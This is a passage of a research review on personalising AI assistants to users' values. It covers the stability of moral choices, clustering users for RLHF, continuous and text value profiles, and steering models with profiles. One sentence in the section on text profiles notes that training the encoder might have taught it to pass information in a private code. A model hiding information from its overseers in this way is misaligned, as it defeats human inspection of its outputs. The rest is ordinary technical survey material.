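Types built from choice data also depend on whether people repeat their choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the order of patients and features shuffled. Many people dropped out, and the researchers analysed those who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

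People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, but an average of about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

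Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the second study, people could go back after each choice, but they did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds on one controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave the usual answer. People changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar priority. This is a problem for any typology built from choices, because close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs competing values.

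Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's choices and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap seems small for a typology, which needs people to resemble their earlier selves much more than they resemble others, partly because the session models were noisier. Each session model learned from about 60 choices, whereas the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time, so much of the apparent inconsistency within a person comes from fitting a model to so few choices.

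Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed 404 who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew. This trend was weak (correlation −0.12), but the sessions covered only about two weeks.

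Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how similar their models stayed from session to session. They compared the 153 people who were unstable on both measures with the 147 who were stable on both. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together. Some gap is inevitable, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that the person would not repeat. But errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since training, which is more worrying for a company that stores labels. This increase was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

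Neither team sorted people into types, but a small change in someone's answers can easily change their assigned type. In the earlier example of two equally common classes, going from 4 caring choices out of 6 to 3 lowers a person's probability of belonging to the first class from 0.80 to 0.31, which changes their label. Even if nobody changed class, about 15% of people would get a different label after answering six new questions of the same kind.

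### Noise and changes of mind

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in a person's answers, such as those that follow reflection or the adoption of new values, from changes caused by fatigue, inattention or other morally arbitrary factors. Designers should build AI systems to follow the legitimate changes and ignore the others.

Suppose scores on family duty have a retest correlation of 0.8, and the company again splits users at the median.

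- **If all the changes are noise,** a label based on one occasion is wrong for about 15% of users. Averaging the two occasions reduces this to 11%.
- **If all the changes are real and lasting,** the latest score is correct for everyone. Averaging it with the old one puts 10% of users on the wrong side.

The same two sets of answers therefore call for opposite policies, and two occasions are not enough to tell which policy is right.

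Measuring people a third time helps separate real change from noise, because real changes should last. If answers vary only because of noise, about half of any shift between the first two occasions should disappear by the third. If the changes are lasting, none of it should disappear on average. Rehren ran this test on the MFQ data and on 241 people's judgments of six dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. Participants judged each dilemma three times, 6 to 8 days apart, the same schedule as in the later paper *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022). For each point a rating first shifted, it tended to shift back by about 0.39 points in the dilemmas and 0.32 points on the MFQ. These figures are closer to the 0.5 expected from noise than to the zero expected from lasting change.

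Two other results also suggest that most short-term instability is probably noise, though they don't rule out some genuine changes of mind. People whose judgment of a dilemma had crossed the midpoint once had 7.6 times the odds of crossing it again. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their judgments, though they should have been if new arguments were the main cause.

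The kidney choices show how hard it is to identify the genuine ones. In later sessions, people with stable answers relied on fewer features of the patients. They may have been getting tired and looking only at what mattered most to them, in which case a system should trust their earlier choices. Or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case it should trust the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

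The assistant could do the same for the user with the ageing father. This user may value independence in January but answer differently in November because they are having a bad day, or because their father has had a fall and they have spent a month visiting care homes. The assistant cannot tell which from a stored label, but it might be able to if it asks what has changed.

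## Training AI models for clusters of users

A developer can cluster users without asking about their values. Assistants sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. The developer can group users by those choices and train a version of the assistant for each cluster. These clusters avoid some of the problems with questionnaires because they come directly from what users want from a model, the subject of the sixth premise. They help only if users differ consistently in the responses they prefer.

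### How a system learns from clusters

Clustering users requires a record of who made each comparison. A developer who trains one reward model for everyone doesn't need this record, but two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, keep it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that PRISM participants rate each response from 1 to 100, so a developer can compare any two responses to the same prompt. Community Alignment participants only pick the best of four responses. Each pick gives three comparisons, between the best response and each of the others, but doesn't show how the participant would rank the other three.

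Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, set out an objective for learning clusters from such data. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's comparisons.) Leaving out a constant, it is:

maximise over r₁, …, r_K: Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ log P(choice *j* of user *i* | rₖ)

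There are K clusters, and rₖ is the reward model for cluster *k*. P is the logit probability from the earlier section on choices, with the reward model's scores in place of utilities. Because of the inner maximum, each user counts only towards the reward model that best explains their choices. With K = 1, the formula describes ordinary training with a single reward model.

A system based on this objective works as follows:

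1. Collect comparisons, each with a user identifier.
2. Choose the number of clusters and start with a different reward model for each.
3. Assign each user to the reward model that gives their whole record the highest probability.
4. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own users, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until users stop moving.
5. Train one language model per cluster to produce responses that its reward model scores highly.
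6. Ask a new user for a few comparisons, assign them by the rule in step 3, and answer with that cluster's language model.

Suppose a new user makes three comparisons. Cluster A's reward model gives the user's choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and cluster B's gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.336 and 0.120, so the rule puts the user in cluster A. If the clusters are equally common, about one in four users with this record really belongs to B. If B is much larger than A, most of these users belong to B, but the rule still puts them all in A because it ignores cluster size. Cluster A's model then answers the user's question about the father and the care home, even if all three comparisons were about recipes.

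Park and colleagues prove that choosing the number of clusters involves a trade-off. With more clusters, the users in each one are more alike, but each reward model has fewer comparisons to learn from. The system therefore uses every user's comparisons to learn one representation, shared by all the reward models, that turns a response into a list of numbers. Each cluster then needs only its own weights on those numbers.

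### Alternatives to hard assignment

In 2024 two other methods changed what happens after clustering. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learned a reward model for each cluster in much the same way but then trained a single language model for everyone. Their objective is:

maximise over π: minᵤ Fᵤ(π) − β × (distance of π from the original model)

Here π is the language model, Fᵤ(π) is the average reward that cluster *u* gets from the model's responses, and β controls how much training can change the model. At each step, the algorithm finds the cluster that the current model serves worst and improves the model for that cluster.

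Suppose one way of answering the care-home question scores 0.9 for a cluster with 80% of users and 0.2 for the other 20%, while another scores 0.6 for both. Training on the average favours the first (0.76 against 0.60). MaxMin favours the second because its lowest score is 0.6 rather than 0.2. The assistant doesn't need to assign users to clusters when it answers, so nobody gets a response meant for the wrong cluster. But the result depends on which clusters the algorithm found. If it wrongly groups a few careless raters into a cluster, their apparent preferences can determine how the model answers everyone.

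*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) models each user individually but lets a user belong partly to several clusters. It represents responses as points in a space and assumes that each user has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, with weights that add up to 1. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights.

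For example, if a "duty" prototype is at 0 on a line and an "independence" prototype is at 10, a user with weights of 0.7 on duty and 0.3 on independence has an ideal point at 3. This user prefers a response at 5 to one at 0.5, because 5 is closer to 3. A system that put the same user in the duty cluster would predict the opposite. PAL therefore falls between a typology and a continuous value profile. It treats a user as a type only when all the weight is on one prototype, and otherwise the user's weights work like a short profile.

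Later methods differ in whether they cluster users. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) links users into clusters according to a threshold and assigns everyone in a cluster the same preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a personal reward function from a set of each user's own comparisons.

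*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) returned to clusters but changed the retraining step. A reward model trained only on a small cluster can overfit its users' labels, so each model also learns a little from users outside its cluster. The size of this "leak" matters for minorities. Suppose a cluster has 10 members with a weight of 1 each, and the other 90 users have a weight of 0.1 each. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, the outsiders have a total weight of 9, nearly as much as the members' 10.

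### Results when researchers build in the clusters

Most of the large gains come from experiments in which researchers created the groups themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

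Their clustering algorithm sorted all 60 simulated training users correctly within four rounds. They then compared language models by how often GPT-4 rated each one's answers above those of the original model. On three datasets, MaxMin's win rates for the minority group were 60%, 56% and 56%, compared with 45%, 46% and 45% for a model trained on a single reward with the ten-to-one mix. Each test used only 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the consistent direction across the three datasets is more convincing than any single difference.

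Chen and colleagues took a dataset of real people's image preferences and added colour filters to the images to create two groups that preferred different filters. At one setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that assumed everyone had the same preferences. In another test, each simulated user had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed only with statements that matched it. PAL's accuracy approached 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests and enough comparisons per user. With too few comparisons, allowing for different preferences could make predictions worse.

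Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking and running robots, with sparse and noisy feedback. Training one policy (a learned way of behaving) for each cluster served users better than training one for everyone or one for each user, on all three of their measures of overall welfare.

These experiments show that the algorithms can find groups and that finding them helps when the groups exist. They cannot show how often real users form such groups.

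### Results with real people

Several experiments on real data use workers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with an identifier for each worker. Park and colleagues took the five workers with the most comparisons and sorted them into two clusters. With one of their two language models, separate reward models for the clusters were significantly more accurate than a single model. But each worker supplied 5,373 comparisons for training, far more than a company could ask of an ordinary user, and five people are too small a sample to support many conclusions about a population.

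Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tested hard clustering on 21 of these workers. They learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each worker, split the workers into two groups by the similarity of their lists, and trained a reward model for each group. The single model chose the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error.

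The similarities between workers are also no stronger than chance would produce. In an earlier run with 8 numbers per worker, Shashidhar and colleagues point to seven pairs whose similarity was above 0.7 or below −0.7. Among the 210 possible pairs, random lists of 8 numbers would produce about seven or eight that extreme. With 16 numbers, the strongest similarity they mention is 0.45, and random lists would usually produce several pairs above that. The two groups may therefore reflect the random starting values of the lists rather than a real difference in taste.

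PAL's advantage also nearly disappeared on real summaries. Chen and colleagues report 59.3% accuracy with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They blame the data, which came from workers whose strict instructions about what makes a good summary left them little chance to express their own preferences. In the original image dataset, different people judging the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

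PRISM and Community Alignment should be a fairer test, because their creators recruited diverse people to capture disagreement. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has 15,000 from five. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted each user's reward as the sum of a shared part and a personal part. They removed the personal parts and checked how much accuracy changed.

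The shared part raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points over an existing reward model, to 67%, on 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The 37 users with at least 250 comparisons did not benefit from personal parts either. For new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and even 50 comparisons did not improve it. Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable benefit on PRISM, where users supplied far fewer comparisons.

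To check that the method could detect differences in preferences, the researchers divided PRISM's users into two groups and altered the data to give the groups opposite preferences. Personal rewards then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared reward.

The table compares a single model with one that allows for differences between users, through clusters, prototypes or personal rewards.

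| Data | Differences built in? | Single model | Model that allows for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with added colour filters (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Fully simulated users (Eldagla and colleagues) | Yes | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM with planted preferences (Eldagla and colleagues) | Yes | 57% | 88% |
| Reddit summaries (Chen and colleagues) | No | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 21 workers (Shashidhar and colleagues) | No | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% |
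| Community Alignment, 200 users (Eldagla and colleagues) | No | about 67% | about 67% |

Users may still want different things despite the null result. Eldagla and colleagues note that their method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that their representation of responses does not capture. They also used only one underlying reward model and fitted rewards to individuals rather than clusters. Pooling similar users reduces noise, so a few clusters might help where personal rewards do not. But if PRISM's participants had fallen into two groups as sharply opposed as the planted ones, the method would probably have found them. Types helped more in other tasks, such as the Swiss experiments on sharing money and Sorensen's predictions of people's ratings, so the result may be specific to comparisons of chatbot responses.

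Large gains on real data are also worth checking for errors. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code for LoRe, a 2025 method for personal rewards, formatted rejected responses differently from chosen ones. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from stray brackets and quotation marks. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

### What the clusters represent

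The clusters are groups of people who prefer similar responses, and those preferences may have little to do with values. In Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiment, for instance, one group liked positive film reviews and another liked short ones. In the summary data, workers could differ over how much detail to include, but their comparisons provide almost no evidence of their views on loyalty, authority or care. Two users who like short, confident answers could be in the same cluster and still disagree about whether the father should move into a care home.

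What people ask can also affect which cluster they are placed in. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses. Someone who mostly asks about politics and someone who mostly asks about cooking might seem to have different preferences because they judged different kinds of text.

Naming a cluster by checking which concepts its reward model favours can be unreliable, because the label could depend on which language model wrote the examples used to identify those concepts. Eldagla and colleagues had language models write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as confidence or repetition, and used the pairs to find the direction in the reward model's representation that corresponds to that quality. When two different language models wrote the pairs from identical instructions, the resulting directions were nearly the same for creativity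 but almost unrelated for repetition, where they pointed slightly away from each other.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking such labels with people. A company could give members of each cluster the MFQ-2 and see whether scores differ between clusters. If a "family and tradition" cluster scores no higher on loyalty or authority than the others, the company should describe the cluster by the responses its members prefer and not use it to guess what they think about family.

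### Opinion groups in a public exercise

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used opinion groups in a real alignment exercise in 2023. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI system using Polis, an open-source platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The organisers turned statements with broad support in both groups into a set of principles and trained a language model on them. As with MaxMin, everybody got the same model, and the groups only influenced how it was trained.

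To form groups, Polis reduces each person's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into a few groups. Polis chooses the number of groups by comparing how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one. This comparison needs at least two groups, so it cannot show that the participants form only one.

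For each statement, Polis can also calculate a "group-aware consensus" by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it makes the ranking of statements depend on the number of groups. Suppose 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with one statement, while 68% of both groups agree with another. The scores are 0.475 and 0.462, so the first statement ranks higher. If Polis split group B into two groups with the same rates of agreement, the scores would become 0.24 and 0.31, and the second statement would rank higher.

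No one seems to have published a test of whether the two groups in this exercise would reappear with other voters or other statements. The organisers could run one by repeatedly leaving out some of the statements and counting how many people change groups. Unstable groups would matter less here than in an assistant that sorts its users, because no individual gets a different answer based on their group. Requiring support from both groups is also a reasonable safeguard against one-sided rules, even if the division between them is arbitrary.

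### Segmentation in deployed assistants

No company with a widely used assistant appears to have publicly described sorting its users by inferred values in 2025 or 2026. Companies have mostly personalised answers for individuals or let people choose a style. ChatGPT, for example, has offered preset personalities since 2025, and its memory feature can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Choosing a blunt personality specifies how the system should phrase its advice about the father, but not which considerations should count. Memory can affect the substance of an answer, but it uses what one person has said and does not require grouping users. A company could group users without announcing it, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody does.

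### Benefits and costs of segmenting users

The best argument for training models for clusters of users is that most users supply little data. Five comparisons were not enough to fit a useful personal reward in Community Alignment, but they might be enough to choose between two well-separated clusters. If so, a new user would benefit immediately from what the system had learned from others.

A few models are also easier to test than one for every user. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons that help people walk. United States regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for the medical versions, which would be very hard to repeat for every user's personal policy. Similarly, a chatbot company can run the same safety tests on four models and publish the differences between them, but it cannot do this for millions of models.

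Segments can also protect minorities whose preferences a single model would average away, as the 42% accuracy in the simulated experiment shows. But the minority needs its own cluster. If a company allows only two clusters, a group with 5% of users may still be a small minority within one of them. Adding clusters makes room for small groups but leaves less data for each cluster. Wu and Bodhwani point out that protecting minorities, matching the population's opinions and helping the worst-off group can call for different weights, so a company has to choose among these goals.

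The harm from assigning a user to the wrong cluster depends on how the models differ. A cluster's model can also exaggerate what its members have in common and so stereotype even correctly assigned users. Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing for this with questions that different groups answer similarly. For instance, if users in both clusters say that the father's own wishes matter most, both models should give that answer.

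Cluster membership can also reveal beliefs that a user never disclosed. Suppose 30% of users are religious, and religious users have an 80% chance of landing in a certain cluster, compared with 20% for everyone else. Learning that a user is in that cluster raises the probability that the user is religious from 30% to 63%. This is true even if the company never asked about religion or gave the cluster a religious name. European data-protection law gives special protection to data that reveal religious or political beliefs, so a company would have to consider what membership in its clusters reveals as well as what it names them.

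Finally, a system can keep users in the wrong cluster by limiting which responses they compare. If it puts a user in the "independence" cluster and then offers only pairs of responses from that cluster's model, both may recommend the care home. The user's choice shows which wording they prefer, but not whether they would have preferred an answer that began with what they owe their father. More such comparisons will not correct the assignment. To correct it, the system would have to include some responses from the other cluster's model, or show users their cluster and let them change or leave it.

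## Continuous value profiles as the alternative

A continuous value profile could describe the user with the ageing father without putting them in the "family and tradition" or "independence" group, neither of which fits them well. A numerical profile might give family duty a weight of 2 and independence a weight of 1. A text profile might describe a user who feels a strong duty to parents but sees good paid care as one way of meeting it. But a system can still make mistakes when it infers the profile from limited evidence or when it uses the profile.

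### A weight for each dimension

Most numerical profiles for language models use the same formula. The reward that user *u* gets from a response *y* is a weighted sum of scores:

reward = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + w_K r_K(y)

The functions r₁ to r_K score the response on K dimensions, and only their weights differ between users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) calls the shared scores "reward features". *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) use the same formula under other names.

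Suppose one answer about the care home scores 0.9 on family duty and 0.3 on independence, and another scores 0.2 and 0.8. A user with a weight of 2 on family duty and 1 on independence gets a reward of 2.1 from the first answer and 1.2 from the second. The logit model turns the difference of 0.9 into a 71% chance of preferring the first answer. A user with the weights reversed would prefer the first answer 43% of the time.

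To build such a system, developers first learn the shared dimensions from many people's comparisons. They then keep those dimensions fixed and estimate only each new user's weights, finding the ones that make that user's choices most probable. If a new user picks the duty-focused answer in five comparisons like the one above, the probability of those choices is 0.18 with weights of 2 and 1, but 0.014 with weights of 1 and 2. The first set therefore makes the choices about 13 times as probable. The full search covers all possible weights, but it is an ordinary logistic regression, which a computer solves quickly.

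Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The system had to learn its own features without access to these 13. After 10 comparisons from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices, and it adapted well after about 30 comparisons. Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary reward model worked no better than leaving the model unchanged. The ordinary model's training data combined everyone's choices without identifying who made them, so its dimensions did not capture what people disagreed about.

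Barreto and colleagues also show mathematically that collecting comparisons from more people is better than collecting more from each person. Extra comparisons from the same raters reduce the noise in their answers but provide no information about people who took no part. If this noise and the differences between people are equally large sources of variation, the bound on the model's error is about seven times lower with one comparison from each of 10,000 people than with 100 comparisons from each of 100 people. This result applies to the part of the model that everyone shares, and a single comparison still provides very little information about anyone's personal weights.

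### Sparse data and the pull towards the average

Ordinary users supply few comparisons, so a system that trusts them completely will mistake noise for personal taste. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each user's estimate towards the population average. In its simplest form:

estimated weight = average + [n / (n + c)] × (user's own estimate − average)

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, and *c* is the noise in one comparison divided by the real variation between users. Suppose the average weight on family duty is 1, a new user's comparisons alone suggest 2, and *c* is 20. After five comparisons the system uses a weight of 1.2, and after 60 it uses 1.75. If users hardly differ, *c* is very large and every user's weight stays close to the average.

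Eldagla and colleagues build this into training by penalising a person's weights for deviating far from the population's. On the Community Alignment data, LoRe largely memorised individual choices, fitting 99.5% of those it was trained on but predicting only 61% of new ones. The penalised model fitted 72.5% of the training choices and predicted 67% of new ones.

LoRe also requires weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With a single shared dimension, it therefore cannot represent somebody who dislikes what others like. On simulated users with opposing tastes, LoRe with one dimension predicted 51% of choices, while the model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe did nearly as well with two dimensions, since one could represent liking a quality and the other disliking it.

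A single set of weights doesn't show how sure the system is about a user. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) addresses this by inferring a range of plausible values for a hidden variable that describes the user and serves as an input to the reward model. But Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when data are sparse, the reward model can learn to ignore the variable, which leaves everyone with the same reward. To prevent this, they add imaginary annotators who make the opposite choices to the real ones and whose profiles should mirror theirs.

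*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents variational reward factorisation (VRF), which represents each user's position as a distribution and pulls the user's profile towards patterns that many users share. VRF treats each comparison as a noisy reading of the user's position and gives more weight to precise readings. For example, a reading of 2 with a variance of 1 and a reading of 6 with a variance of 4 give a combined estimate of 2.8 with a variance of 0.8. VRF then compares the user's distribution with several shared patterns and sets the user's weights according to how close each pattern is.

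### How much numerical profiles improve predictions

The table shows how often five methods predicted which response a user preferred, averaged over users from the training data and new users. All the figures come from the VRF experiments, which trained the methods on the same small language model.

| Method | Simulated users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
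| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

VRF did best everywhere, but its advantage over the shared model was 4.9 percentage points for simulated users and less than half that for real people. In the simulation that produced the 4.9-point advantage, each user's taste was a mixture of ten reward models, with nearly all the weight on one. When the mixtures were more even, the advantage shrank to 1.9 points. The largest gain for profiles therefore came from a simulated population that resembled a typology more than a continuum.

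Bose and colleagues originally reported a much larger gain on PRISM, where LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices and a shared model 62.5%. They have since told Eldagla and colleagues that the formatting error described in the previous section affected their results. In the VRF experiments, LoRe and the shared model performed equally well.

It is also unclear how much of VRF's 1.7-point gain on PRISM comes from personal weights. The gain is measured against a separately trained model, and VRF also changes other parts of the training. One change makes the system learn less from a comparison when the shared patterns disagree about it. Without that change, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model's. Eldagla and colleagues ran a stricter test that removed only the personal parts, and they found no loss.

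VRF has a clearer advantage in calibration. On PRISM, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model, though the improvement did not appear in every dataset. Calibration matters for an assistant that has to decide whether to adapt its answer at all.

### Profiles written as text

A list of weights is hard for a user to read or correct. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each person with a short text. An encoder, which is a prompted language model, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes down the values that might explain them. A decoder, a second language model, uses this text to predict how the person will rate something new. The researchers trained only the decoder, which kept the profiles in ordinary language. Training the encoder might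 have taught it to pass on information in a private code.

They used six datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions on US opinion | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hate speech | Whether a text is hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
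| Habermas | Survey questions on UK opinion | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |

Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a value, a right or a duty, such as a duty of care, rather than a person. Its "ratings" are the judgments that follow from it. Results on this dataset show how well text can represent thousands of separate values, but not how those values combine in a person.

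Half of the raters in each dataset trained the decoder and the other half tested it, so every test involved new people. Sorensen and colleagues measured how useful a description was by how much it reduced the decoder's log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The share of information that a profile keeps is:

(loss with no information − loss with the profile) / (loss with no information − loss with past ratings)

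If the losses were 1.00 with no information, 0.85 with a profile and 0.80 with the past ratings themselves, the profile would keep 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the reduction in loss that the past ratings provide.

On the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the usable information. That doesn't mean they explained 70% of the differences between people, since even the full list of past ratings removes only a fifth of the loss in the example above. People can read text profiles, which is the reason to use them, but if only accuracy matters, a system should keep the ratings, which predicted better on all four datasets.

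Profiles also held more usable information than demographic details in every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA, where the details included political affiliation, a strong predictor of answers to political questions. Elsewhere, demographics helped little, and combining them with a profile generally worked best. The results for Habermas and PRISM are much less certain because those datasets are small. This is unfortunate because PRISM is the only one of the six that records which chatbot responses people prefer.

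### The clustering test

Sorensen and colleagues also tested how much information a few groups could preserve. They had the decoder predict how someone with each of 100 profiles would rate every item. An algorithm then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that best explained everybody's ratings when each rater was assigned only one. New raters joined the group whose profile best fitted their earlier ratings. Raters didn't need to have rated the same items.

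Grouping people into two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in their past ratings on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. On both datasets, eight clusters predicted about as well as thousands of individual profiles. The OpinionQA clusters also recovered political ideology without any demographic data. One consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives, and another mostly of self-described liberals.

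This is some of the best evidence for segments, but it doesn't show that the segments are distinct groups. The two DICES profiles describe people with a high tolerance for offensive language and people who react strongly to it, which sounds like two ends of a scale. The numbers also fit a scale. Individual profiles kept at least 70% of the information, so two clusters kept between 60% and 86% of what individual profiles did on DICES, and between 51% and 73% on OpinionQA. In the earlier table, splitting a single normally distributed dimension into two groups keeps 64% of the variance, which lies within both ranges, and splitting it into eight keeps 97%. Variance and log loss are different measures, but they roughly track each other when effects are small.

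The comparison also slightly favours the clusters. The algorithm chooses a person's cluster by checking which profile predicts their past ratings, whereas the encoder writes an individual profile without checking its predictions. That check may explain some of the clusters' success.

Clusters did much worse on the other two large datasets, but still kept at least 20% of the information. There is no reason to expect ValuePrism's 4,500 different values to fall into eight groups. The hate speech result is more relevant to typologies because it concerns human raters. Their profiles differed on several specific points, such as profanity, stereotyping and strongly worded opinions, and a few groups cannot represent many combinations of these. Sorensen and colleagues note that their algorithm may also have missed better clusters. Still, the contrast fits the earlier argument that a few segments are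 enough only where one dimension explains most of the disagreement.

### Steering a model with a profile

A profile helps only if the assistant can follow it. *VALUEFLOW* tested this by telling ten language models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a particular value. The tests covered 32 values and 500 prompts. A judge model then ranked each answer among reference texts whose strength on that value was already known.

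The instructions worked better for some models and values than for others. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a long way in both directions, while Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted little, especially when asked to reject values such as benevolence. Conformity barely changed in either direction. Hedonism was easier to increase than to decrease. All ten models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

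Combining values was harder. When the instructions gave one value the strongest positive setting and four others weaker or negative ones, that value largely determined the answer. Negative settings weakened the values they applied to but rarely reversed them. A detailed profile can therefore end up working much like a type when the assistant writes its answer. If a user has a strong sense of family duty and a moderate wish for independence, the assistant may write an answer that is almost entirely about duty.

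Value profiles did improve predictions of survey answers in the same work. The researchers built a profile for each of 22 demographic groups in OpinionQA from 5% of the data, then asked three models to predict each group's most common answer. Compared with only naming the group, using the profile raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. With Phi-4, accuracy rose by 13 points for religious groups but fell by 3 for regional groups. These profiles describe groups, so the test doesn't measure differences between individuals within them.

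*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to score each available response on several attributes, with a few scored examples as a guide. The system then picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target, without asking a model to play a person with certain values. Suppose a user's target is 0.8 for care and 0.3 for authority. A response that scores 0.9 and 0.7 is 0.41 away, and one that scores 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.22 away, so the system picks the second.

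They tested this on moral questions, with scores for six moral foundations, and on general chatbot responses, with scores for qualities such as correctness and length. Seven levels on each of six foundations give 117,649 possible targets, and the system can switch between them without scoring the responses again. With a large model, it chose the right response 58.9% of the time on the moral questions and 68.4% on the general ones. Describing the target in the prompt instead gave 54.8% and 57.2%. Prompting also worked poorly for targets that put little weight on morality, because the models still tended to choose moral-sounding responses.

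These moral results are modest. A response counted as "right" if it was the closest to a target profile that the researchers, not users, had chosen. Nobody checked whether a person with that profile would prefer the response.

### Adapting to examples without a stored profile

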